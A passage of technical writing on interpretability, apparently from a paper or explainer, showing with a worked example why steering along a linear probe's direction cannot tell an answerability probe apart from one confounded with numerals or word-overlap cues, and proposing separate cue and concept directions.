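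This doesn't mean the probes had found a confound. One vector can push a model to abstain because the model can give the same reply to every question, but each puzzle needs different arithmetic. A signal that a solution is on track doesn't contain the next step, so amplifying it may not help the model find that step.

Steering can't clear a probe that mixes a cue with the target concept. The difference of means in the numeral example is $w = u + 0.8v$, where $u$ is the direction for answerability and $v$ the direction for numerals. Adding a vector of length one along $w$ moves the activation by

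$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.8^2}} \approx 0.78 \text{ along } u, \qquad \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{1 + 0.8^2}} \approx 0.62 \text{ along } v$$

If the model's decision depends only on answerability, the probe's direction will still steer it 78% as strongly as a pure answerability direction would. The experiment will appear to validate the probe, even though adding a numeral to a question changes the probe's score.

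Steering also cannot expose a cue that the model itself uses. A model may abstain when a passage shares few words with the question, whether or not the passage contains the answer. A probe that detects shared words would predict unanswerability in many datasets, and steering along its direction would change how often the model abstains, because the model relies on the same cue as the probe.

Steering with separate directions for the cue and the concept can reveal such a shortcut. Both directions can be found from the versions of the pens problem, since some differ only in the number of numerals and others only in whether the needed quantity is present. If steering along the numeral direction alone makes the model more likely to answer, the model's decision depends on numerals. A probe that also depends on numerals may then predict fairly well whether the model will abstain, but poorly whether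 the question has an answer.
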